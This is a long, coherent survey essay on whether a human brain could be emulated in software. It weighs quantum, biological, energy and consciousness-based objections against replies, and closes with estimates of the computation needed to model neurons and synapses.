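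He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so each of them would have to be on both sides of the cell membrane at once. The membrane is about 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick, while the quantum wavelength of a water molecule at body temperature is only about 0.03 nanometres, so a collision with one molecule would reveal which side an ion is on. With a million ions exposed to constant collisions, the superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds.

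For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge that other physicists had suggested could travel along the tube. To be conservative, he ignored collisions with water and counted only the pull of the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid. He calculated that the superposition would still last only about 10^-13 seconds. A kink takes around 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short microtubule, about five million times as long. Thoughts and movements take far longer, from about a hundredth of a second to a second.

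In 2002 Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition, because Penrose's theory involves much smaller separations than the kink does. They estimated that the superposition would last 10 to 100 microseconds. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later analysis of the dispute, reports that they made a mistake about the temperature at which decoherence takes place. Even 100 microseconds would be short for a theory whose conscious events last around 25 milliseconds, though Hameroff and his colleagues suggested ways cells might shield microtubules for longer.

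The physicist Henry Stapp had a different quantum theory of the mind, designed to explain how a person's thoughts can influence the brain. It does not rely on quantum computation. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), he replied to Tegmark's paper of the same title that decoherence does not harm his theory and even plays a constructive part in it. If thoughts did affect the brain in ways that its physical state does not determine, an emulation of that state alone would miss those effects, but nobody has measured any.

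Both sides can cite more recent experiments. In 2024 a team led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that they took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under anaesthesia. This fits Hameroff's view that anaesthetics work by acting on microtubules, but quantum effects are not needed to explain it. Neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that interferes with them could affect anaesthesia in many ways. The same year, Philip Kurian's group at Howard University reported evidence that molecules in microtubules can emit ultraviolet light collectively, even at room temperature. This is a quantum effect, but it lasts only billionths of a second, and nobody has shown that neurons compute with it.

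Physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy more directly tested the idea that gravity causes quantum states to collapse. The simplest version predicts that matter gives off faint radiation, and in 2021 they reported that they had searched for it without finding it. Penrose's own version may not involve any radiation, so this result does not rule it out. None of these experiments tests whether the collapse is uncomputable, which is the part of the theory that would rule out emulation.

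### Rosen's self-producing organisms

Rosen's argument in *Life Itself* (1991) would apply to every living thing. Rosen uses Aristotle's term "efficient cause", meaning whatever brings something about. The efficient cause of a statue is the sculptor, not the marble. A machine's efficient causes come from outside, since somebody else has to build and repair it. Rosen thought that an organism, by contrast, produces all its own efficient causes.

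He described this with three functions. Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into products B. The enzymes and other parts that carry out metabolism wear out, so a repair function, Φ, uses B to make more of f. Something must then make Φ. Adding a new function for this would only raise the question of what makes *that*, so Rosen gave the job to B, which the cell already has:

f(A) = B,  Φ(B) = f,  B(f) = Φ

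Rosen called this arrangement closure to efficient causation. He thought all organisms have it, and claimed to prove that no system with it has a Turing-computable model. If he was right, a program might imitate parts of what a cell does, but not all of it.

Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstructed Rosen's proof and found a flaw. In the version Rosen used for the proof, f makes both B and Φ. He assumed that every function in a machine belongs to a particular part, so f has to consist of two parts. The repair function then has two parts to maintain, so it must split as well, and nothing maintains one of its halves. Adding more parts only moves the problem to another part. Rosen concluded that no machine could close the loop.

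Chu and Ho objected that ordinary machines break the rule about functions and parts. They imagined a working computer built in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to simple rules. Next to the computer is an identical region in which every cell is idle. If the computer runs in that region instead, the cells in the first region no longer contribute to the calculation, so what a cell does for the machine depends on the rest of the grid. The proof therefore fails to separate organisms from machines, though Chu and Ho did not claim to have shown that software can be alive. *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (Chu and Ho, 2007) traces the proof to two crucial assumptions, one of which is that analysing a machine into parts is simply the reverse of building it from them. Rosen's defenders, notably A. H. Louie, rejected Chu and Ho's criticism.

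Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, took a more direct approach and wrote Rosen's loop in a form that a computer can run. They used the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for functions, which can express anything a Turing machine can compute. In this notation, a function can take other functions as input, or even itself. Substituting Rosen's equations into one another gives:

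f = ((f A) f)(f A)

Here (f A) means "f applied to A". The equation can be solved, although it looks circular because the unknown f appears on both sides. Let G be the function that turns any x into ((x A) x)(x A). Solving the equation then means finding an f that G leaves unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that finds such an f for any function, so the solution is f = Y G. In effect, the program f produces the program B, which produces the program Φ, which produces f again. Programmers have long written simpler self-producing programs, called quines, which print their own source code.

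The loop never finishes, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rosen counted a function as simulable only if a Turing machine could calculate its value and halt. Mossio and colleagues point out that programs that never halt are an essential part of the theory of computation. Excluding them from biology would be odd, since an organism dies when its metabolism stops.

Mossio and colleagues accept Rosen's point that a cell builds its own machinery, whereas no program builds the computer it runs on. That difference could matter to whether a simulated cell is alive, but it matters less to how the cell behaves, just as a game runs correctly on a console emulated on a laptop, even though the console did not build the laptop. Mossio and colleagues also admit that their solution is not a realistic metabolism. They suspect that a full model of life might be uncomputable for other reasons, such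 as turbulence inside cells, but they know of no formal argument for this.

### Relevance and new uses for things

Others have since reached Rosen's conclusion by considering how organisms deal with an unfamiliar world. Roli and colleagues base their argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an organism finds around it. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door shut, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms therefore cannot deal with such uses, and that only organisms can take advantage of new ones. They conclude that AI based on algorithms will never be truly general.

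But a program does not need a list of everything it might produce. Chess programs do not store every possible position. A good enough physics simulation could show that a screwdriver would hold a door shut, even if its programmer had never thought of that use. A person's brain has no complete list of uses for a screwdriver, so an emulation of that brain would not need one. Roli and colleagues also discuss a riddle that seems to be about algebra until one notices that the answer is the number of closed loops in the printed digits. They think such changes of perspective are beyond algorithms, but language models now solve riddles of this kind, perhaps with the help of similar ones in their training data.

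Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a more general argument. An organism could pay attention to any number of things and has to pick out the few that matter to it. An algorithm can only work on a problem that someone has already defined. If another algorithm defined the problem, it would need a well-defined problem of its own, and so on forever. Since organisms find what is relevant, they must use a process that is not an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can mimic this process in part, but not that they can capture it completely. If they are right, the physical Church-Turing thesis is false.

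Their argument does show that an organism cannot start from a complete formal definition of relevance, but an emulation would not start from one either. Its programmers would define how neurons or molecules affect one another, and the emulated brain would then work out what matters the same way the original does.

Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins. In their view, it is already finding out what is relevant, though they also call this behaviour an evolved automatism with very little flexibility. Since the 1990s, biologists have reproduced much of the behaviour without defining relevance, using a few equations for how the receptors on the cell's surface respond and adapt to chemicals.

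Jaeger and colleagues also say that nothing in their account breaks the laws of physics, which makes their conclusion harder to defend. A program that followed the physics of every molecule in a bacterium and its surroundings accurately enough would reproduce the bacterium's behaviour, including its ability to identify what is relevant to it. To rule out such a program, they would have to show that the physics is uncomputable, and an argument about relevance cannot show that.

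They also draw on Rosen and emphasise that a cell's processes are impredicative, by which they mean that the processes define and generate one another. Mossio and colleagues had already answered a similar argument from Rosen's followers. They denied that Rosen's loop is impredicative in the mathematical sense, in which a definition refers to a collection that includes the thing it defines. They added that even impredicative systems can be computable. One such system, System F, has helped computer scientists design programming languages.

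### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system. They claim that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer, which would make brain emulation impossible. They also conclude that no machine will match human intelligence, but this requires the further assumption that a machine would have to model a brain to do so.

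They call a system complex not just because it has many parts, but because those parts can change their behaviour and new kinds of interaction can appear. Energy constantly flows through the system, and its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. Such systems are often non-ergodic, which roughly means that watching one for a long time does not reveal stable probabilities for what it will do next.

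This is a serious problem for a model that learns statistical patterns from past behaviour, because the patterns may change. An emulation instead applies rules to the brain's parts, so it does not depend on the brain's overall behaviour following stable statistics. If learning changes those parts, the emulation also needs rules for learning.

There is also no theorem that systems with these properties are uncomputable, and some programs have several of them. Chu and Ho mention Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990. It contains small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for the computer's resources. Parasites that Ray had not written soon evolved and changed how the other programs survived. Tierra is far simpler than a living ecosystem, but it shows that software can produce new kinds of parts and interactions.

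The atmosphere also has many of the properties on Landgrebe and Smith's list. Sunlight keeps it in motion, its history matters, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast it. Forecasters have still gained about one day of useful warning per decade since the 1980s. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly call weather models approximations, but an approximation may be enough for brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only behaviour that the original brain might have produced, and weather models already do something similar when they simulate realistic storms that never happened.

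Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they argue from what modellers don't know. Meteorologists have had reliable equations for moving air since the nineteenth century, but nobody has equally reliable equations for a neuron that is learning, growing new synapses and responding to hormones. An emulation that got these slow changes wrong might behave normally for an hour and then go badly wrong over several months. More research could reduce this ignorance about neurons, and Landgrebe and Smith would need a separate argument to show that it is permanent.

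### Lee on the missing designer

The most practical of these arguments comes from Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the post that prompted Hanson's defence of emulation. Lee pointed out that an old computer is easy to emulate because its designers specified which details matter and which programmers can ignore. Nobody designed the brain, so it has no specification, and modellers must guess what to leave out. Lee thought that some of their guesses would always be wrong. He argued that the errors would compound, as they do in weather forecasts, so a functionally equivalent copy of a brain would never be possible. He later insisted that he saw computers as the exception and brains as similar to the many other natural systems that computers simulate poorly.

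The blog Weird Things responded that nobody designed physics or chemistry either, and scientists simulate both every day. It also accused Lee of confusing simulation with prediction. A few lines of code can generate results indistinguishable from real coin tosses, but they cannot predict how a particular coin will land. A coin is much easier to simulate than a brain, because only the equal odds of heads and tails matter. The distinction is still sound, and compounding errors rule out only exact prediction.

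Engineers have also emulated hardware without a specification. Around 2010, a group of enthusiasts photographed the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and their connections, and used the result to build a simulation that could run old Atari games. This method closely resembles the plan for emulating a brain.

It worked partly because engineers had designed the chip so that only high and low voltages mattered, which meant a very simple rule for each transistor was enough. The important thing the brain may lack is therefore this clean separation between relevant and irrelevant details, rather than a document. Hanson thinks evolution provided something similar, because brains have to process signals reliably. Lee's argument is a good reason not to assume this, but only experiments on neurons can show how much detail matters.

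The protein-folding example in Lee's second post also concerns computing time, because protein folding is believed to be NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that is fast in every case, and the time known methods need can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. If simulating a brain were similarly hard, even decades of faster computers might not be enough.

Some of Lee's readers objected that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and Lee agreed that this was an important caveat. One reader added that nature does not solve the worst cases either. A protein settles into a stable shape through a physical process, without searching every possible shape for the best one. A brain emulation would likewise only need to calculate what each part does next, not search for a best answer. If the parts don't share large quantum states and the number of connections per part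 stays the same, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, not exponentially. Lee was right that nature does a great deal in parallel, and a computer that handles the parts one at a time will be correspondingly slow. The total amount of work depends on which parts the model has to include.

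## The view that brain computation depends on its material

Some critics of emulation accept that a program could in principle calculate everything a brain does, but object that the brain's way of computing depends on living tissue. Some of them think no other material could do the same computation with a feasible amount of resources. Others think software might reproduce the brain's behaviour and still have no mind.

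### Practical medium independence

A process is medium-independent if different materials can carry it out, because only its formal organisation matters. In Morse code, for example, only the lengths of the signals matter, so people can send the same message with a lamp, a whistle or a pencil. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term in 1985 to describe formal systems, including the ones that computers run. Philosophers disagree about whether it applies to brains. Zoe Drayson argues that it applies to any computation a brain performs, because to compute is to implement a formal system. The physical properties of neurons affect how the computation happens, but in her view they are not part of what makes it that computation.

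Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, replies that this settles very little. Nobody has shown that the brain implements a formal system. Even if it does, running that system on other hardware might take "a data centre the size of Asia". She proposes a more practical test. A system's functioning is practically medium-independent if and only if it meets two conditions:

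1. It has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the system's known capacities.

For the brain, only cognitive capacities count. Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different materials in this sense, but metal and plastic discs in a mechanical calculator presumably are not. "Feasibly" means with resources that humans could reasonably expect to have, without speculative technology.

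The two conditions are hard to meet together. A description may include every molecule, but the more it includes, the harder it is to run. Chirimuuta thinks today's artificial neural networks meet the first condition but fail the second, because they leave out the brain's chemistry. A model with all the chemistry might meet the second but fail the first. The brain is medium-independent in practice only if some model meets both. Sandberg and Bostrom in effect assume that such a model exists when they assume scale separation and simulation tractability.

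Chirimuuta thinks it unlikely that brain computation can be separated from its material, because of how evolution uses resources. For example, a person signalling with one arm conveys one bit per signal if the arm can only be up or down. If the observer can tell 16 angles apart, each signal carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, as much as four up-or-down arms. But this richer code relies on the way arms move, so it is hard to transfer to, say, a lamp with an on-off switch.

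Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so animals benefited from getting as much signalling as possible out of it. Most signalling in the brain relies on local chemical reactions that use little energy, while spikes, which use more, carry fast, precise messages over long distances. Computer engineers, by contrast, let a few voltages determine the result and use energy to stop everything else from interfering, for example by running cooling fans. Chirimuuta argues that brains could not have evolved to work this way because it would take too much energy, and that the brain therefore uses so many properties of its material that no other material could feasibly replace it.

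This contradicts Hanson's argument that a reliable signal processor has to keep its signals separate from its other internal activity. Using more of a cell's properties to carry signals saves material, but noise can disturb each of them. Chirimuuta accepts that noise limits how many properties a brain can use, but she does not estimate the number. Spikes, which either happen or don't, suggest that evolution sometimes favoured signals that resist noise, even at the expense of more material. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose comparison of analogue and digital computing Chirimuuta uses, concluded that a mixture of the two is the most efficient.

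Efficient signalling can also take little computation to simulate. A computer can store any of the arm's 16 angles in four bits. Much more computation goes into calculating how thousands of chemical signals affect one another, interactions that occur physically in a cell. The amount depends on how many signals the model needs and how often it has to update them. Chirimuuta gives no figure for the energy required, but suggests that someone estimate it to find out whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to a cosmic limit. Yet she has already concluded that reproducing the brain's abilities on digital hardware is not feasible, a conclusion that depends on that estimate. Her argument gives good reason to expect emulation to use far more energy than a brain, but it does not show that emulation is impossible.

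### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter route. "Substrate independence" is another name for medium independence, and his argument against it goes like this:

1. Any real system that processes information depends on energy to do it.
2. That energy depends on what the system is made of.
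3. So the processing depends on what the system is made of.
4. So thinking and computing are not independent of their material.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. A letter's delivery depends on a van, and the van depends on its fuel, but the letter contains the same words whether the van runs on diesel or electricity. He defines "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. Changing a computer's material changes how much energy it uses and how fast it runs, but it can still produce the same results. Supporters of substrate independence claim only that the same computation can run in different materials, so they can agree that it needs more energy or time in some than in others.

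The argument works better as a warning about practical limits. Thagard cites a 2020 estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time. That is about the output of a nuclear power station, and 25 million times the roughly 20 watts the brain uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $50,000 an hour, which a government could afford but few people could for long.

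The estimate also depends heavily on the chip. IBM's TrueNorth, another of Thagard's examples, has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. About 86,000 of these chips would have as many neurons as a human brain and use about 6 kilowatts. This comparison favors the chip because each of its neurons has only 256 inputs and follows a very simple rule, and because the total leaves out the energy needed to connect the chips. Still, TrueNorth is made of ordinary silicon, so a large part of the energy gap comes from how engineers arrange the material rather than from the material itself. Simulating more biological detail would take more energy, especially if, as Thagard argued in 2002, the proteins inside neurons also compute.

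Thagard points out that speed matters too, since an animal that takes too long to recognise a predator will not survive. An emulation controlling a robot would face the same problem, but if the emulation were in a virtual world, its operators could slow that world down to match the emulation's speed.

A different argument treats energy as part of how the brain works, not just as something it uses. *Questioning Computationalism* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that neurons must compete for energy, and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. The post's first response is that software can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades. That seems right about behaviour. If neurons fire less or lose synapses when they run short of energy, a model can reproduce this by giving each neuron an energy level and a rule for what happens when the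 level falls.

Thagard concludes that nobody can assume human thinking will transfer to computers, but he does not think his argument makes artificial intelligence impossible. He calls the question of transfer an empirical one, and most supporters of emulation would agree.

### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think the brain has no program that can be separated from its tissue, a view they call biological computationalism. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic describes three features of biological computation. It is hybrid, meaning that discrete events such as spikes and continuous processes such as the diffusion of ions constantly affect each other. It is also "scale-inseparable", because causal processes span ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain at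 once. Finally, the need to save energy shapes everything from how the brain learns to which patterns of activity are stable. He concludes that in a brain, "the algorithm is the substrate".

Software can reproduce the first feature without much difficulty. Even very simple spiking neuron models are hybrid, because the voltage changes smoothly until it reaches a threshold, and then the program records a spike and resets the voltage. A digital computer can approximate the smooth part as closely as needed.

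A finite-precision simulation would not be good enough if the brain relied on infinitely precise quantities. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proved in the 1990s that an idealised neural network whose connection strengths were arbitrary real numbers could compute things no Turing machine can. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) lists this as one way that the brain could turn out to be uncomputable. The network's extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number, which can store the answers to problems that no program can solve. A synapse can't use all those digits because its strength is noisy. If noise makes the strength uncertain by one percent, only about the first seven binary digits are meaningful.

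Scale-inseparability is a more serious claim, because it amounts to denying scale separation. But scales can be more or less separable. If a model of a neural circuit leaves out the states of individual ion channels, and the resulting errors are smaller than the circuit's own noise, the two scales are separate enough for Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, even though ion channels affect the circuit. Milinkovic's list starts with ion channels, not the atoms inside them, so he too seems to accept that details stop mattering below some level.

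A brain's design can reflect an energy limit that doesn't apply to its emulation. Engineers design aircraft to save fuel, but a flight simulator can reproduce how those aircraft fly without burning any. It can also simulate running out of fuel, as long as it tracks how much is left.

These replies concern what an emulation would do, while Milinkovic and Aru are mainly interested in whether it would be conscious. Milinkovic expects digital systems to become more capable, but thinks capability is only part of what a mind needs. He denies making a "biology or nothing" argument, saying that a machine made of some new material might be conscious if it computed the way the brain does. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not yet shown why consciousness needs these three features. The features may just be ones shared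 by the only conscious things anyone has studied.

### Entanglement by evolution

Evolution gives another reason to expect the brain's levels to be hard to separate. Engineers keep software and hardware apart because the same program has to run on many machines. A brain's "program" never has to run on anything else, so there was no selection pressure to keep it portable. Evolution also builds on whatever is already there. Once later features rely on an earlier one, changing the earlier one would break them, so it stays in place. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this "generative entrenchment". In the human eye, for instance, light has to pass through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it. This arrangement is odd, but too much of the eye now depends on it for it to change easily.

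The brain's chemistry shows the same history. Cells used the amino acid glutamate to build proteins long before there were brains, and it is now the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. When it breaks down, it produces adenosine, which makes people sleepy. Coffee works largely by blocking adenosine's receptors. A modeller who treated ATP only as an energy source would therefore miss part of why people need sleep.

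There are many such mechanisms, so it would be surprising if none of them mattered. If 30 mechanisms each had an independent 10 percent chance of being important, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. But an important mechanism may still take little extra computing to include. Giving every neuron its own adenosine level would add 86 billion numbers to a model that already needs a few hundred trillion for its synapses, an increase of well under 0.1 percent. The computing requirements become a problem only if the model has to track individual molecules, or calculate their concentrations in very small volumes at very short intervals.

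The brain's computation also can't depend entirely on particular molecules, because the brain keeps replacing them. Most proteins in a neuron last for days or weeks, while some memories last for decades, so those memories must depend on a pattern that survives the replacement of its parts. That pattern might still be molecular, such as the number of receptors at a synapse, and experiments are needed to find out how much molecular detail it includes. We can infer from evolutionary history that the brain is probably messier than a computer, but we can't infer how much messier.

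### Would an accurate emulation be conscious?

Suppose all these practical problems can be solved and an emulation behaves just as the original person would. Searle argued that it would still have no mind, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Thagard similarly says that simulated ocean waves "are not wet", and thinks it just as plausible that simulated thinking would not be conscious.

Chandaria and colleagues compare the storm with a pocket calculator. A program that simulates a calculator really adds 2 and 2, because addition depends only on the pattern of the steps. A storm depends on water and wind, which a simulation of a storm leaves out. Comparing the brain to a storm therefore assumes that consciousness depends on the brain's material, which is what the two sides disagree about, just as comparing it to a calculator would assume the opposite.

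For behaviour, the calculator is the better comparison. A brain controls speech and movement mainly by sending signals along nerves. If an emulation calculated the right signals and sent them to a robot, the robot would really move. A simulated brain would not release real hormones into the blood, but it could control a device that did.

People who think consciousness needs more than the right pattern disagree about what else it needs. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that it depends on being a living organism. On his theory, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to keep it alive, and feelings are how those predictions seem from the inside. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats metabolism, rather than a system's causal organisation, as the decisive factor. It also cites an argument that implies the right material is not enough: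 living neurons wired into a computer would not automatically give its states any meaning, because they would no longer be part of an organism that maintains itself.

The philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis", as Chandaria and colleagues describe it, is that consciousness may require the electrochemical machinery that carries out the brain's functions, and not just the functions. Block's evidence comes from comb jellies, a group of marine animals. At one stage of life, at least some of them have an almost entirely electrical nervous system, and few people think they are conscious. Animals that are better candidates for consciousness use chemical synapses. But comb jellies also have much simpler nervous systems and behaviour than those animals, and either could explain why they seem less likely to be conscious.

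### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known argument that the material doesn't matter. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He defines functional organisation by how many parts a system has, which states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on the inputs.

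He begins by assuming the opposite. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, called Robot, has the same organisation as the original but no experiences. Now imagine turning the person into Robot by replacing neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness has to disappear somewhere along the way, and Chalmers considers two possibilities:

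- It vanishes suddenly. In that case, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of abrupt jump found nowhere else in the laws of nature.
- It fades. In that case, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might be at a basketball game, seeing only a pale pink while sincerely praising the bright red uniforms. Joe would be rational and conscious, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.

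Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that Robot is probably conscious. Searle had imagined a third outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in them could correspond to a new thought like "I'm going blind".

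Thagard objects that replacing neurons with chips, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, wouldn't work because chips are too big to fit among neurons, run at different speeds and need a different kind of energy. He also notes that artificial hearts, which are far simpler, were still only temporary replacements decades after a patient first received the Jarvik mechanical heart in 1982. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* cites Chirimuuta's argument that a perfect stand-in for a neuron would have to be closer to a duplicate than to an electronic chip. Chalmers answers that his principle is conditional, so if no silicon system can have the brain's organisation, the principle does not apply to silicon. This protects the principle, but the thought experiment then cannot show that emulation is possible, only suggest that an emulation with the right organisation would be conscious.

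Whether a program on an ordinary computer has that organisation is a separate question. Chalmers's chips are separate physical parts that affect one another directly, while a computer may use one processor to update millions of simulated neurons in turn. He argues that this makes no difference, because the parts could gradually share their work until a single worker did everything and kept written records of each part's state. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware, disagree. They could accept that a brain made of chips was conscious and still deny that an emulation on a conventional computer was.

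The main weakness of the argument is how heavily it relies on Joe's judgement about his own experience. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that Robot is conscious. Those people already believe that a system can sincerely describe experiences it doesn't have, so they have little reason to trust Joe when he describes his. Chalmers would reply that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious and rational, and that such beings are not normally so wrong about themselves. But every known conscious, rational being has a brain made entirely of neurons, so someone who thinks that neurons matter can reasonably doubt that the rule extends to Joe.

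Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid both of Chalmers's possibilities. Mogensen suggests that an experience might be a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, in the way that water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. Similarly, removing grains of sand from a heap eventually leaves something that isn't a heap, but no single grain makes the difference. Halfway through the replacement, there would be no fact about whether Joe was having the original, vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a fainter one. The experience would therefore not vanish suddenly, and no conscious person would be badly mistaken about what they were experiencing.

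This proposal works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers deny, and if experiences are patterns of the whole brain. Mogensen considers the second assumption the weaker one. It also seems strange that whether Joe is in pain could depend on something as vague as what counts as a brain. Still, the proposal is consistent, so Chalmers has not ruled out the view that the material matters, though he has shown that anyone who holds it must accept either something odd about the halfway cases or something controversial about consciousness.

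Chalmers also imagines a version that someone might one day try, in which surgeons install a silicon copy of one small circuit in a person's brain, with a switch that passes control between the copy and the original. If the material affected experience, an apple might look red with one circuit in control and blue with the other. Chalmers thinks it absurd that the person could fail to notice the change. But he admits that running the experiment would be pointless, because the copy works just like the original and the person is bound to report that nothing changed.

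## How much computation the brain's electrical signalling takes

Whether anyone could feasibly reproduce the brain's abilities in another material depends partly on how much computation a good enough model needs, which Chirimuuta left open. The most thorough attempt to estimate this is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software.

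An emulation might need more than that, because a program could do the same tasks by different methods and without any particular person's memories. But Carlsmith's main method is to add up the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses, so his result also serves as a rough estimate for an emulation at that level of detail.

He calls this the mechanistic method. It starts from the premise that what happens inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore leave out the rest of what happens inside the cell. The total is then the computation needed to pass spikes across synapses, decide when each neuron fires, and model learning and any other signalling.

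### Spikes arriving at synapses

Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and then needs to know how often a spike reaches each one. Many earlier estimates used about 100 spikes per second, which is almost certainly too high. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 per second, and these recordings may be biased towards more active neurons. On one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

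Energy gives a tighter limit, because spikes are expensive. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex can afford an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At 1.8 per second, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 synaptic events per second

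10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 synaptic events per second

In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Computing this takes one addition. The numbers don't have to be very precise, since a synapse's strength seems to hold only a few bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. In real synapses, the effect rises and falls over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations to model this. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per arriving spike, to leave room for other complications, and gets 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

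This assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Some simulators update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, however few neurons are firing. Sandberg and Bostrom generally counted this way and gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking network, though Carlsmith points out that their method should have given more, since 10^15 synapses with ten operations per step come to 10^19. Much of this computation is avoidable. IBM's 2009 cat-scale simulation updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

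### Deciding when to fire

A neuron model also has to compute from those inputs when the neuron spikes. Carlsmith compares several models, rounding the number of neurons up to 10^11.

| Model of each neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model with one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
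| Deep network fitted to a cortical neuron | About 10^7 per ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed compartment model of that neuron | Perhaps 10^10 per ms | 10^24 |

The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations to describe how the ion channels that produce a spike open and close. Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model replaces these with two simpler equations that can still reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons.

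Although synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, firing decisions could take as much computation as synapses do, because a model usually has to update a neuron's voltage even when the neuron is silent. At one spike per second and one update per millisecond, the model makes a thousand updates for every spike.

Simple models have predicted neurons' spikes fairly well in tests. In 2005 Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner reported that a two-variable model predicted 96 percent of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Real cells are harder to predict. A two-compartment model that Richard Naud and colleagues fitted to rat neurons in 2014 matched about half the spikes, or 72 percent after allowing for trial-to-trial variation in the cells' own responses. In many of these tests, researchers inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites,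 where a neuron in a living brain combines thousands of separate inputs.

Carlsmith uses a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions. He bases the upper figure on a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which he thinks would be more than enough. Some of the experts he consulted expected the true requirement to be higher. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for the mouse, 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, would come to between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain's 86 billion neurons. That is near the top of Carlsmith's range or slightly above it, which makes sense because their model has up to five compartments per neuron.

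### Learning and slower signals

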